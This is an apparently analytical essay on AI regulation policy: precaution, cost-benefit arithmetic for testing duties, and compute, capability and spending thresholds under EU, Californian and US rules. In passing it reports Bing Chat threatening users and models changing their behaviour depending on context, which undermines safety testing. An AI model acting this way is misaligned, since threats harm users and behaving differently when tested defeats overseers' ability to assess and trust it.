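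The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by forecasters who expect much faster progress, disputes the distinction. Nuclear war has no agreed probability either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent, and two groups of skilled forecasters once disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in one. The reply also cites early March 2020, when some commentators thought the prospect of a pandemic depended too much on unproven assumptions to be worth worrying about. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor treat deep uncertainty as if it were evidence of safety.

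The criticism of the distinction is sound, since there is no sharp line between the two kinds of uncertainty, but the accusation is partly unfair. Astronomers took more measurements when the asteroid's threat was speculative, rather than ignoring it. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to do the equivalent for AI by funding research on risks and requiring companies to disclose more about how people use AI and how it fails.

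### Weak and strong precaution

Supporters of early action usually appeal to the precautionary principle, whose versions differ greatly in strength. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference, contains a weak version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This removes an excuse for delay without requiring any particular measure. Strong versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something new. A strong version applied to AI would forbid developers to release a model, or perhaps even to train it, until they had shown that it was safe.

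The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Suppose a government blocks a model because it might help someone attack a power grid. The model might also have helped the grid's engineers find a weakness before attackers did, so blocking it creates a risk of a serious attack too. Nobody can show that either course is safe, so a regulator who applied the principle evenly could neither permit the model nor forbid it. Sunstein thought people escape this contradiction in practice by noticing only some of the risks. He did not object to the weak version, which he thought useful against interest groups that demand unambiguous evidence before anyone regulates them.

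Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, defended a middle position in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), arguing that a precaution should be proportionate to how plausible and how severe the threat is. He divided proportionality into two tests, consistency and efficiency. Consistency requires that the version of the principle that recommends a measure not also count against it. Efficiency favors the cheaper of the measures that pass the first test, provided it works.

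Under a rule that governments should act when there is a scientifically plausible way for a model to contribute to mass deaths, a duty to test the model before release passes the consistency test, because a few weeks of testing have no comparably plausible way of causing mass deaths. A worldwide ban on training large models might fail it, because such models may help with vaccines or with defending hospitals against attack, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands creates dangers of its own. The efficiency test is then whether a cheaper measure, such as a written risk assessment, would be enough.

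Steel's answer works against Sunstein's objection when the two sides of the comparison clearly differ, but it is less decisive when they are close. A long delay to a model that speeds up drug research could also lead to deaths, and people will disagree about how plausible that is. Applying the principle then still requires a judgement about the evidence, with the same standard of evidence for both sides.

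An EU court drew a similar boundary in 2002, when it ruled on Pfizer's challenge to a ban on using one of the company's antibiotics to make farm animals grow faster. Officials feared that the practice would make bacteria resistant to drugs that people needed, but nobody had proved it. The court upheld the ban and held that authorities need not wait until a danger is fully apparent, but may not act on a purely hypothetical risk based on conjecture that nobody has verified scientifically. By that standard, authorities may act on AI-enabled cyberattacks, for which tests and incidents provide evidence, well before there is proof that AI could shut down a region's hospitals. It is harder to justify acting on scenarios that rest only on a thought experiment.

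### Waiting for evidence and producing it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says governments face an "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Researchers at Google DeepMind faced the same choice when they planned their safety work. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), they accept that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but reject waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm would be severe. They address some risks now and defer others until more is known about the relevant abilities. Deferral is safe only if the evidence arrives before the harm does, which they expect provided that safety research speeds up alongside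 the technology. A legislature has more reason to doubt that deferral is safe, because it needs time to pass a law after the evidence arrives.

Casper and colleagues think that much of the dilemma comes from treating evidence as something that appears on its own. Developers hold much of the evidence and often have reasons not to share it. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that occasionally threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, since a worried engineer's email may later help the other side in court. Legislators who refuse to require disclosure until they have more evidence therefore make that evidence harder to get.

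Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do, from "process" regulation, which governs how they do it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that ignorance may be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because the required documents and tests would provide the missing knowledge. They list 15 such measures, including registering models, assessing risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had adopted 14 of them at least in part, all except letting courts compare a developer's documents with those of its peers.

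They defend compute thresholds on the same grounds. They agree with Hooker that compute can be a poor proxy for risk, and would want careful cost-benefit analysis before using it to stop anyone from deploying a model. But if crossing a threshold only requires the developer to register, a mistake means some unnecessary paperwork. They add that compute and cost thresholds may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

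The historical examples that Casper and colleagues use deserve some caution. They compare calls for "evidence-based" AI policy with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' long campaigns for delay, but we know only in hindsight that the warnings about tobacco were right. Warnings that came to nothing, such as the panic over Halley's comet in 1910, are easier to forget. The comparison also implies bad faith in people who ask for evidence, though they may be sincere. Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, whose 2024 article Casper and colleagues criticise most sharply, asked for a high standard of evidence only where governments pursue "highly committal" policy, which is close to Casper and colleagues' own view of substantive rules. Casper and colleagues do fairly complain that five of the article's writers had undisclosed ties to AI businesses.

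Critics might object that process rules produce information that may lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded people, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. Their reply holds when the information is honest and accurate, but it is weaker if the rules produce long documents that nobody can check, or if officials mistake ordinary faults for signs of catastrophe.

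### What a duty has to achieve to be worth its cost

One common way to judge a safety rule is to compare its cost with its expected benefit, which is the size of the harm multiplied by the reduction in its probability. The numbers in the following examples are invented. Suppose a testing duty costs 5 million euros for each model, and the harm it guards against would cost 100 billion euros. The duty pays for itself if it reduces the probability of that harm by at least:

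5 million / 100 billion = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000

A duty is worth its cost only if it lowers the probability of harm by at least 1 in 20,000. If the duty halves the risk, the risk must have been at least 1 in 10,000 to begin with.

Now suppose that experts' estimates of the reduction range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000.

| Reduction in probability | Expected benefit (euros) | Benefit minus cost (euros) |
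|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 10,000 | −4.99 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 100,000 | −4.9 million |
| 1 in 20,000 | 5 million | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 million | +95 million |

At the lowest estimate, the duty wastes almost all the money spent on it, and at the highest it returns twenty times its cost. Averaging the two doesn't settle whether the duty is worthwhile, because the answer depends on the type of average. The ordinary average is about 1 in 2,000, which makes the duty worth ten times its cost. The geometric average, which is halfway between the two estimates in orders of magnitude, is 1 in 100,000, which makes the duty worth a fifth of its cost.

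Expected-cost reasoning requires the ordinary average, with each estimate weighted by its credibility. The highest estimate then has enormous influence on the result. In the example, a 5 per cent chance that the most pessimistic expert is right justifies the duty, whatever the other experts think. For this reason, Bates warns in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting contest, that averages mislead when estimates of AI catastrophe span several orders of magnitude.

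The duty is also harder to justify, though it may still be worthwhile, if the threshold catches many harmless models. If only one in ten of the models above the threshold could contribute to the harm, society pays 50 million euros for each test of a model that could, and the reduction in risk needed for those models rises from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000.

A test is useful because somebody may act differently once they know the result, and economists call the resulting gain the value of information. The example has so far left out this step and treated testing as if it made a model safer by itself. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing the 100-billion-euro harm, so its expected loss is 1 billion euros. A safeguard that removes the danger costs 50 million euros, and a test costs 5 million. The table gives the expected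 cost of each policy for one model, in millions of euros.

| Policy | Spending on tests and safeguards | Expected harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Require the safeguard for every model | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Perfect test, then the safeguard if needed | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Test that catches 70% of dangerous models | 10.6 | 6 | 16.6 |
| Test that catches 50% of dangerous models | 10.4 | 10 | 20.4 |

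The last two tests also raise a false alarm for 10 per cent of safe models, whose developers then pay for a safeguard they don't need. In this example, requiring the safeguard for everyone is the worst policy and using a good test is the best, although the test doesn't prevent harm on its own.

A good test is also worth having across a wide range of opinions about the risk. The perfect test is better than both doing nothing and requiring the safeguard for everyone if the chance that the model is dangerous is between about 0.5 and 90 per cent. An official who puts that chance at 1 per cent and a colleague who puts it at 50 per cent would disagree about compulsory safeguards, but both should want the test. Someone who puts it at one in a million should not, so considering the value of information makes the decision less dependent on disputed probabilities, but not independent of them.

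In the bottom row of the table, a test that misses half of the dangerous models costs slightly more than it is worth. Real tests may be getting harder to rely on. According to AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, models can alter their behaviour depending on the context they are running in, which creates new problems for safety testing. A test is also worthless if officials and developers would do the same thing whatever the result. However, a result about one model can inform decisions about similar ones, a benefit the table leaves out.

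### Tiny probabilities of vast harms

An advocate can always make a rule pass the cost test by imagining a bigger harm. Suppose the advocate values human extinction at minus 10^20 euros because it would also prevent every future life. The duty costing 5 million euros is then worthwhile if it reduces the probability of extinction by 1 in 20 trillion. No evidence could confirm or refute such a small effect. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God.

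One reply is that requiring tests could also carry a tiny chance of enormous harm. Testing might delay the one model that would have stopped a future pandemic, or push development to a country with no safeguards. If a chance of 1 in 20 trillion is enough to count, these possibilities count too, and the calculation can't show whether to require testing. Steel's demand for a plausible threat and the Pfizer judgment's exclusion of conjecture both prevent this problem, because they require some evidence before the size of the harm is considered.

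However, the objection applies only where the probabilities are tiny, and that has to be shown. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent by 2100 comes to roughly 1 in 20,000 a year. That lies between the levels that British nuclear regulators treat as broadly acceptable and as intolerable, and those levels are for the death of a single member of the public. Narayanan and Kapoor think even the superforecasters may have greatly overestimated the risk. They may be right, but we cannot assume the probability is tiny if nobody knows what it is.

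They also worry about risks whose probability isn't tiny. If billions of lives are at stake, even a 1 per cent risk seems to justify stopping AI development altogether, though no method supports that estimate. The usual answer is that the weaker the evidence for a rule, the lighter its burden must be. This departs from strict expected-cost reasoning, which already accounts for weak evidence by lowering the probability of harm, so there must be a separate reason to count that weakness again when limiting the rule's burden.

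There are at least two good reasons to require stronger evidence for drastic measures than for light ones. First, if a test or a year of incident reports would show whether a drastic measure is necessary, it is often better for governments to collect that information before acting, unless the harm could arrive in the meantime or the delay would make it impossible to prevent. The second reason is political. Citizens who bear a heavy restriction can fairly ask for reasons they can examine, and a forecast of a 1 per cent risk is a weak one. A light duty needs less defence because the people it affects lose less if it turns out to be pointless.

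### Which duties the arguments can support

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight Institute in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor propose a way to match the burden of an intervention to the evidence for it. They accept that precaution is sometimes right, but want a stronger justification the more an intervention has three features: it restricts people because of anticipated harm, it burdens someone other than the person who would do the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. A compute threshold has the first feature and usually the second, since it burdens the developer rather than the criminal who misuses the model. President Biden's executive order also bypassed normal lawmaking, while the European and Californian laws did not, because elected legislatures passed them.

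The duties that may follow from crossing a threshold need very different amounts of support.

| Duty | Evidence it needs | Arguments that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | A plausible risk that officials cannot yet assess | Weak precaution; the case for producing evidence; the sceptics' own proposals |
| Testing | A plausible risk, and a test good enough to change a decision | The same, and the value of information |
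| Mitigation | Signs that this model, or models like it, could do the harm | Proportionate precaution; expected cost, if the estimates roughly agree |
| Prohibition | Strong evidence about a particular model, and no lesser measure that would work | Proportionate precaution in grave cases; strong precaution, if it were consistent |

Reporting requirements are the easiest to justify, and the two camps hardly differ on them. In a 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor favour transparency requirements, reports of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers, because these would help whether AI turns out to be an ordinary technology or an uncontrollable one. These "no regret" policies, as they call them, can be defended without estimating the probability of extinction.

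Testing has nearly as much support. In their May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor list auditing among the points on which both camps agree, and think that evaluations before release could give defenders time to prepare, if done well. Casper and colleagues include assessments by independent third parties in their list. The argument for testing is strongest for cyber offence, where a test can measure how far a model gets in attacking a network. It is weaker for manipulation of the public, because it is less clear which test results should change a decision.

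Some mitigations should require more evidence of risk than others. It makes sense to require a developer to protect a model's weights from theft before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous, because the cost is moderate and a theft cannot be undone. Requiring the model to refuse a wide range of questions about biology takes something useful away from students and researchers, so it ought to depend on evidence that the model could really help someone make a weapon.

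Narayanan and Kapoor would put more of the effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and schools find security weaknesses in their networks. Such measures work against dangerous models that a threshold misses, and they restrict AI developers very little. But the measures need public money and cooperation between many agencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American federal government has been poor at supplying either. Resilience measures that have not been carried out don't remove the need for safeguards on the model.

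Training compute cannot justify a prohibition by itself, because it is only a filter. There would be much stronger evidence for banning a model that had repeatedly attacked real targets during tests and whose developer could not stop it. In the United States, there is also a constitutional obstacle. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how the constitution's protection of free speech and other legal limits would make a licensing system for models vulnerable in court. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants far stricter controls on AI, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

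A temporary hold, such as the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed in November 2026, is harder to classify, because it restricts a developer as a ban does but also gives time to learn, as a test does. If, again with invented numbers, a 60-day hold deprives society of benefits worth 20 million euros a day, it costs 1.2 billion euros, or 240 times as much as the test in the earlier example. To justify that cost against a harm of 100 billion euros, the hold would have to reduce the probability of the harm by 1.2 percentage points, or about 1 in 80, where the test needed only 1 in 20,000. An alarming test result about a particular model could justify an estimate that high, but the fact that its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it could not.

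## How the threshold could be updated or replaced

The evidence about AI risks keeps changing, and so does the amount of compute needed to train a dangerous model. Mensch granted in 2023 that discussion of systemic risk should accompany technical progress. Consistent with that view, governments could discuss the risks now and legislate once evidence arrives, or legislate now and let officials change the rules as evidence arrives.

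His post fits the first policy better, because he welcomed the discussion but wanted to keep it out of product safety law. His fallback, evaluating models after training, is closer to the second, because someone would have to keep the tests up to date.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty with both policies in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change its course easily, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and industries depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British Royal Commission on motor cars in the early 1900s, whose members thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

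If a government waits for evidence, control may have become difficult by the time it acts. Developers cannot take back model weights they have published, and legislation is slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, 64 months later. METR estimates that the length of task the best models can finish doubles every seven months over the long run. At that rate, it would double nine times in 64 months, or grow about 500-fold.

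On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to forbid the company to give foreign nationals access to the model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw it from the public altogether. The United States had no federal law on frontier models at the time. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, leaves open whether the decision was wise, but objects that officials had to improvise with powers meant for other purposes, on doubtful legal ground and without due process for the company. He wants Congress to build expertise and legal powers before the next case. The episode also slightly supports the view that no special law is needed, since the government acted within days without one.

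Collingridge advised preferring choices that are easy to correct. He was thinking of technologies, but the advice also suits laws, where it favours adjustable rules over both fixed rules and waiting. But laws can become hard to change, because companies hire staff to comply with them, officials organise their work around them, and anyone who benefits from them will defend them. An early rule may also be aimed at the wrong problem, as the Royal Commission was when it focused on dust. The second policy therefore avoids the dilemma only if officials can change the rule in practice and actually do so.

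### How the European threshold can change

EU legislators expected the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations to go out of date. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators.

The Commission would make the change through a delegated act, a regulation that it writes itself within limits set by an existing law. The European Parliament and the national governments do not have to approve it, but either can block it within three months, or six if they extend the period. This is much simpler than amending the Act. However, the article sets no deadline, and the Commission decides when a change is necessary. The Commission also has clearer power to change the number than to replace compute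 as the measure, so dropping compute altogether would probably require new legislation.

Two bodies can advise the Commission. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can alert it to a model that seems to belong in the higher class or to pose a concrete risk at EU level. An alert may lead the Commission to designate that model, but it does not change the threshold. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's own scientific service, has worked on how training compute, capability and reach could each help to classify models, but its advice is not binding.

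Officials who wanted to update the figure would first have to decide whether to raise or lower it. A threshold that marks a fixed level of ability should fall as algorithms improve, whereas one that picks out the leading models should rise with the largest training runs. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year and the largest runs grow fivefold. Three years after the deal of December 2023, the two aims give:

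fixed ability: 10^25 / 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23

leading models: 10^25 × 5^3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^27

The two figures differ by a factor of more than 3,000. The Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities mostly supports the higher one. But if the aim is to catch dangerous abilities, better algorithms would justify a lower figure, and Article 51(3) lists them as one reason to change the threshold.

The public proposals have been to raise the threshold. Campos (2025) reported in *The EU Code of Practice* that chairs of the Code's drafting groups had publicly suggested 10^26, which would leave the AI Office with far fewer models to deal with. Campos, who runs SaferAI, an organisation that advises on AI risk management, was relaying the chairs' view second-hand. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 experts and EU governments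 had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. He expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the following months.

The EU's July 2026 amendment of the Act did not change the compute threshold, and no delegated act appears to have changed it by early December. The amendment also left the systemic-risk duties on their original timetable, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

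The Commission has some reason to hesitate. Bertuzzi describes a conflict between adapting the rules and keeping them predictable, and developers plan large training runs long in advance. Raising the threshold tenfold at the end of 2026 would also keep the number of models it covers below the April 2025 level for only about a year, if the number above 10^26 grows steadily to Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028. About 30 models were above 10^25 in April 2025, and on that path about 30 would be above 10^26 around the end of 2027.

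Legislators could avoid repeated amendments by setting the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for instance at a tenth of its compute. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that only 14 to 16 new models a year would exceed such a threshold. But developers rarely publish how much compute they use, so a company might not know what the threshold was. As the threshold rose, it would also stop covering models whose abilities had justified scrutiny a few years earlier, just as more developers became able to build them.

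The Code of Practice can also reduce the burden without moving the threshold. Campos gives the example of Anthropic training Opus, Sonnet and Haiku at once. If it shows that Opus, the most capable, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little extra work to do on them. This is a sensible answer to the growing number of models from established developers, but it is much less help to a newcomer with a single model just above 10^25.

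Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* argues that the Act will remain relevant as AI improves because it assesses these models by their capabilities and impact. This fairly describes the Act's definitions and the power to designate a model. The compute threshold used for most of the initial sorting is the weak part, because it stays the same until the Commission amends it.

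### What the California report recommended

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report considers four kinds of threshold, based on the developer (such as its number of employees), the resources used to make the model (such as training compute), the model's performance in tests, and the model's effects (such as how many people use it). It compares them by when the result is known, how easy it is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it.

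They concluded that compute was the most attractive measure of cost, but that most laws should combine it with something else. They thought general facts about a developer, such as its size, were a poor basis for rules. They found test results and observed effects promising but hard to use in practice. They also advised legislators to choose a threshold that fits the law's purpose, and to allow both the measure and the number to be replaced.

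*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, also treats compute as a filter and calls for a procedure for updating it. It adds that courts could consider compute even where no law sets a threshold. In a negligence case, for example, a very large training run might be one sign that the developer should have foreseen a harm. But a court usually considers that question only after somebody has been hurt.

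### Testing capability directly

Testing what a model can do measures its danger more directly than counting the operations used to train it. Tests would have ranked DeepSeek-R1 above GPT-4, even though GPT-4 probably took more compute to train. But a developer has to train a model at least partly before anyone can test it, so the results come late. Models may also behave differently during tests, and developers may not try hard enough to bring out their abilities. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, for instance, models got further when testers gave them a larger token budget.

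A developer can easily avoid regulation under a capability threshold by testing its model badly, which lowers the model's score without weakening the product. Cutting training compute to stay below a compute threshold usually does weaken the product. A law based on capability therefore needs testers who are independent of the developer.

Scores near the cut-off also depend partly on luck. Suppose a law puts a model in the higher class if it solves at least 60 of 100 hacking tasks. A model with a 57 per cent chance of solving each task would still reach 60 in about three of every ten runs of the test. Adding tasks would reduce the problem, but good ones are expensive to write.

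Capability thresholds also go out of date. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, cites figures showing that AI agents' success rate on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, rose from 5 to 96 per cent in about two years. A cut-off of 50 per cent would have selected exceptional models at the start of that period but hardly distinguished between leading models by the end. Officials would have to replace the test, which takes more expertise than changing a number.

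CEPS wants the AI Office to be able to evaluate models' offensive cyber abilities without relying on what developers report. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos. The Commission's formal power to demand access, which began that August, should help with models on the European market, but it does not provide the staff and equipment needed to run the tests.

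### The American order of June 2026

The United States has tried a capability test without any compute threshold. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave several departments 60 days to develop a way to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The Treasury, the electronic intelligence agency NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work. The director of the NSA then consults the head of CISA, White House advisers and others before determining how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

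The benchmarking process is classified, and officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Secrecy has advantages because developers cannot train a model to do well or badly on tasks they have never seen, and a published list of the most worrying abilities could help attackers. But a developer cannot calculate in advance whether its model will qualify, as it can with a compute threshold. Outside researchers also cannot check whether the test is sound or whether officials apply it equally to every company.

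The Federal Register text contains no procedure for appealing a designation, and the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A European provider, by contrast, can contest its classification before the Commission and then in the EU courts.

The lack of an appeal matters less because taking part is voluntary. Developers may ask the government to assess a model while it is still in development, which partly solves the problem of late results. They may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, whom they and the government choose together. Under the order, this arrangement cannot be read as a compulsory licence. A rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis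 by the lobbying firm BGR.

A developer that declines to take part has no obligations under the order, but the action against Fable 5 came ten days after Trump signed it, so a company could reasonably wonder how voluntary its cooperation was. The order also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was exceptionally good at helping people make biological weapons but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The order makes good sense as a source of early information for network defenders. It would be a poor template for compulsory duties unless Congress added a right of appeal and some independent check on the secret test.

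### Regulating companies by their spending

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy at the White House in 2025, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed regulating developers instead of models. The rules would apply to companies that spend above a set amount on AI research and development, perhaps around $1 billion a year. They argue that much of the risk comes from how a company works as a whole, including its security and its use of unreleased models, and that newer training methods make the compute used for any one model less informative.

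Officials can know a company's spending before it trains a particular model, and auditors already check company accounts. Duties on the company could also cover an internal experiment like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face, whichever models it used. This is an advantage over European rules, which depend on whether a model counts as being on the market.

The California report questioned thresholds based on facts about the developer, but its objection is stronger against employee numbers than against research spending. A laboratory with 200 staff can train a leading model, but it would struggle to do so without a great deal of money. Still, spending is an imperfect measure of danger. A spending threshold would cover a company that spent $2 billion on software for driverless cars, unless the law excluded it. It would miss a small developer that copied a leader's methods, even though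 that developer's model might be just as good at hacking.

A more radical proposal would base the threshold on a company's market value. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), the National AI Charter Act outlined by Representative Pramila Jayapal would require AI companies to hold a federal charter and renew it every ten years. Those worth $1 billion or more would need the approval of Congress. But a valuation depends on what investors expect to earn, so a company could cross the threshold in a boom and fall below it after a crash without any change to its models.

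The number of users is a better guide to some harms than compute or spending. A model that gives slightly biased answers does more damage with 100 million users than with 1,000. But nobody can count users before release, and a dangerous model may have very few. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with only a select group of organisations because it thought the model's cyber abilities were dangerous, so a threshold based on users would have missed it.

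### The federal bill

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft would have had to pass through as many as eight House committees, so Obernolte and Trahan split most of it into 11 bills and put the safety rules for the most powerful models in a separate one. They introduced that bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

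The safety rules do use compute. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then sorts the developers of such models by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

| Class of developer | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duty added |
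|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a risk framework, with a yearly audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

A developer must meet both figures to be in a class. The bill counts spending by affiliated companies and ignores how a company books it for accounting or tax purposes, which should make it harder to avoid the spending threshold by moving or reclassifying costs. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, said the bill would cover only a "handful of companies" and not start-ups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

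The Commerce Department would have to review the thresholds at least every two years. It could raise them by regulation, with at least 180 days' notice, but it could not lower them. This is odd because the bill also tells officials to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model. If officials found that a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could help someone build a weapon, they would have to ask Congress for a new law. The ban on lowering the thresholds protects companies from a sudden extension of their duties, but the notice period already provides much of that protection. The European power is better designed because it lets the Commission raise or lower its threshold.

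The bill is more flexible about testing. It requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, and lets licensed verification organisations choose how to assess developers against this general standard. Each organisation must explain how its methods will keep up with the technology, and can lose its licence if those methods become obsolete. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this approach, argues that competing verifiers can keep pace with the technology, unlike fixed rules.

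Competition among reviewers could also lower standards, because the companies they review pay them. Bullock makes this objection to the audits that Illinois will require, and thinks federal rules on licences and conflicts of interest could prevent the problem. He made that point about the June draft, which he considered the best federal proposal so far but opposed because it would override too many state laws. The flexible part of the bill applies only to the richest developers of models above a fixed threshold of 10^26 training operations. Even improved verification methods will therefore not be used on a model below that threshold unless its developer also has one above it.

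Overriding state laws also matters for updating the threshold, because states can try different rules while Congress debates. The draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would keep stricter state laws in force, but she had not released the full text ten days later (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*).

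At the start of December the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a House vote in December. Any bill that Congress does not pass before the new members take their seats in January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think it is still unclear what form the party's AI policy will take.

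### Combining the tests

Legislators can combine two tests by requiring a model or its developer to meet both, or at least one. California's heavier duties and the FRONTIER Act apply only when both tests are met. Under the European Act, meeting either is enough, because the Commission can designate a model that falls below the compute threshold.

Suppose two tests each flag 80 per cent of dangerous models and 20 per cent of harmless ones, and their errors are unrelated.

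| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models caught |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 80% | 20% |
| Must meet both tests | 64% | 4% |
| Must meet either test | 96% | 36% |

Requiring a model to meet both tests spares nearly all the harmless models but misses more than a third of the dangerous ones. Real tests are less independent than assumed here, since companies that spend the most also tend to train the largest models, so the differences between requiring both tests and accepting either would be smaller. The choice should depend on the duty imposed. Accepting either test is reasonable if the duty is to file a short report, because a false alarm does little harm, but a heavy restriction should require more than one sign of danger.

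Regulators could also apply a compute test first and a capability test second. A low compute threshold, say 10^24, could require developers only to run a short standard test and report the result, and a high score would then trigger the heavier duties. If 500 models a year were above the lower threshold and the test cost 50,000 euros, developers would pay 25 million euros a year in total, as much as five of the full 5-million-euro tests in the earlier example. The plan depends on a cheap test that rarely misses dangerous models, which is more realistic for cyber offence than for manipulation.

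### One efficient model under each rule

Suppose a small company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, and the model scores as well as the leading models on cyber tests. The company earns $40 million a year, spends $150 million a year on research, and plans to sell the model to a few hundred customers.

| Rule | Is the model covered? | When would officials know? |
|---|---|---|
| EU threshold of 10^25 | Only if the Commission designates it | After tests, if somebody alerts the Commission |
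| EU threshold raised to 10^26 | Only if the Commission designates it | The same |
| Threshold lowered to 3.7 × 10^23 | Yes | Before training |
| California SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act | No | The model triggers no report |
| US order of June 2026 | Probably, if the company takes part | During development or before release |
| Research spending above $1 billion a year | No | The model triggers no report |
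| Large number of users | No | Only if sales grow |
| Compute above 10^24, then a capability test | Yes, if the test works | Soon after training |

The model's estimated training compute is a fifth below the 10^25 threshold for the European presumption, so the presumption does not apply. The true total could be above 10^25, because the Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would still leave this model out, and officials would have to rely on designation for many others. The lowered threshold would easily cover the model, but it would also cover a great many models that give no reason for concern.

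If a company with $2 billion in yearly research spending had trained the same model, the spending rule would cover the company from the start. The two American compute rules would still miss the model, because they exclude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, whatever the company's revenue or spending. The federal order would probably identify it, but participation is voluntary, and the companies most likely to be careless are the least likely to take part.

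Designation, which can rest on test results, is the most useful existing compulsory power in this case. It would work well if the company sold access through its own servers, because the Commission could require safeguards or restrict the service, but much less well if the company had already published the weights. In January 2025 Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, but, as CEPS points out, anyone could still download the model.
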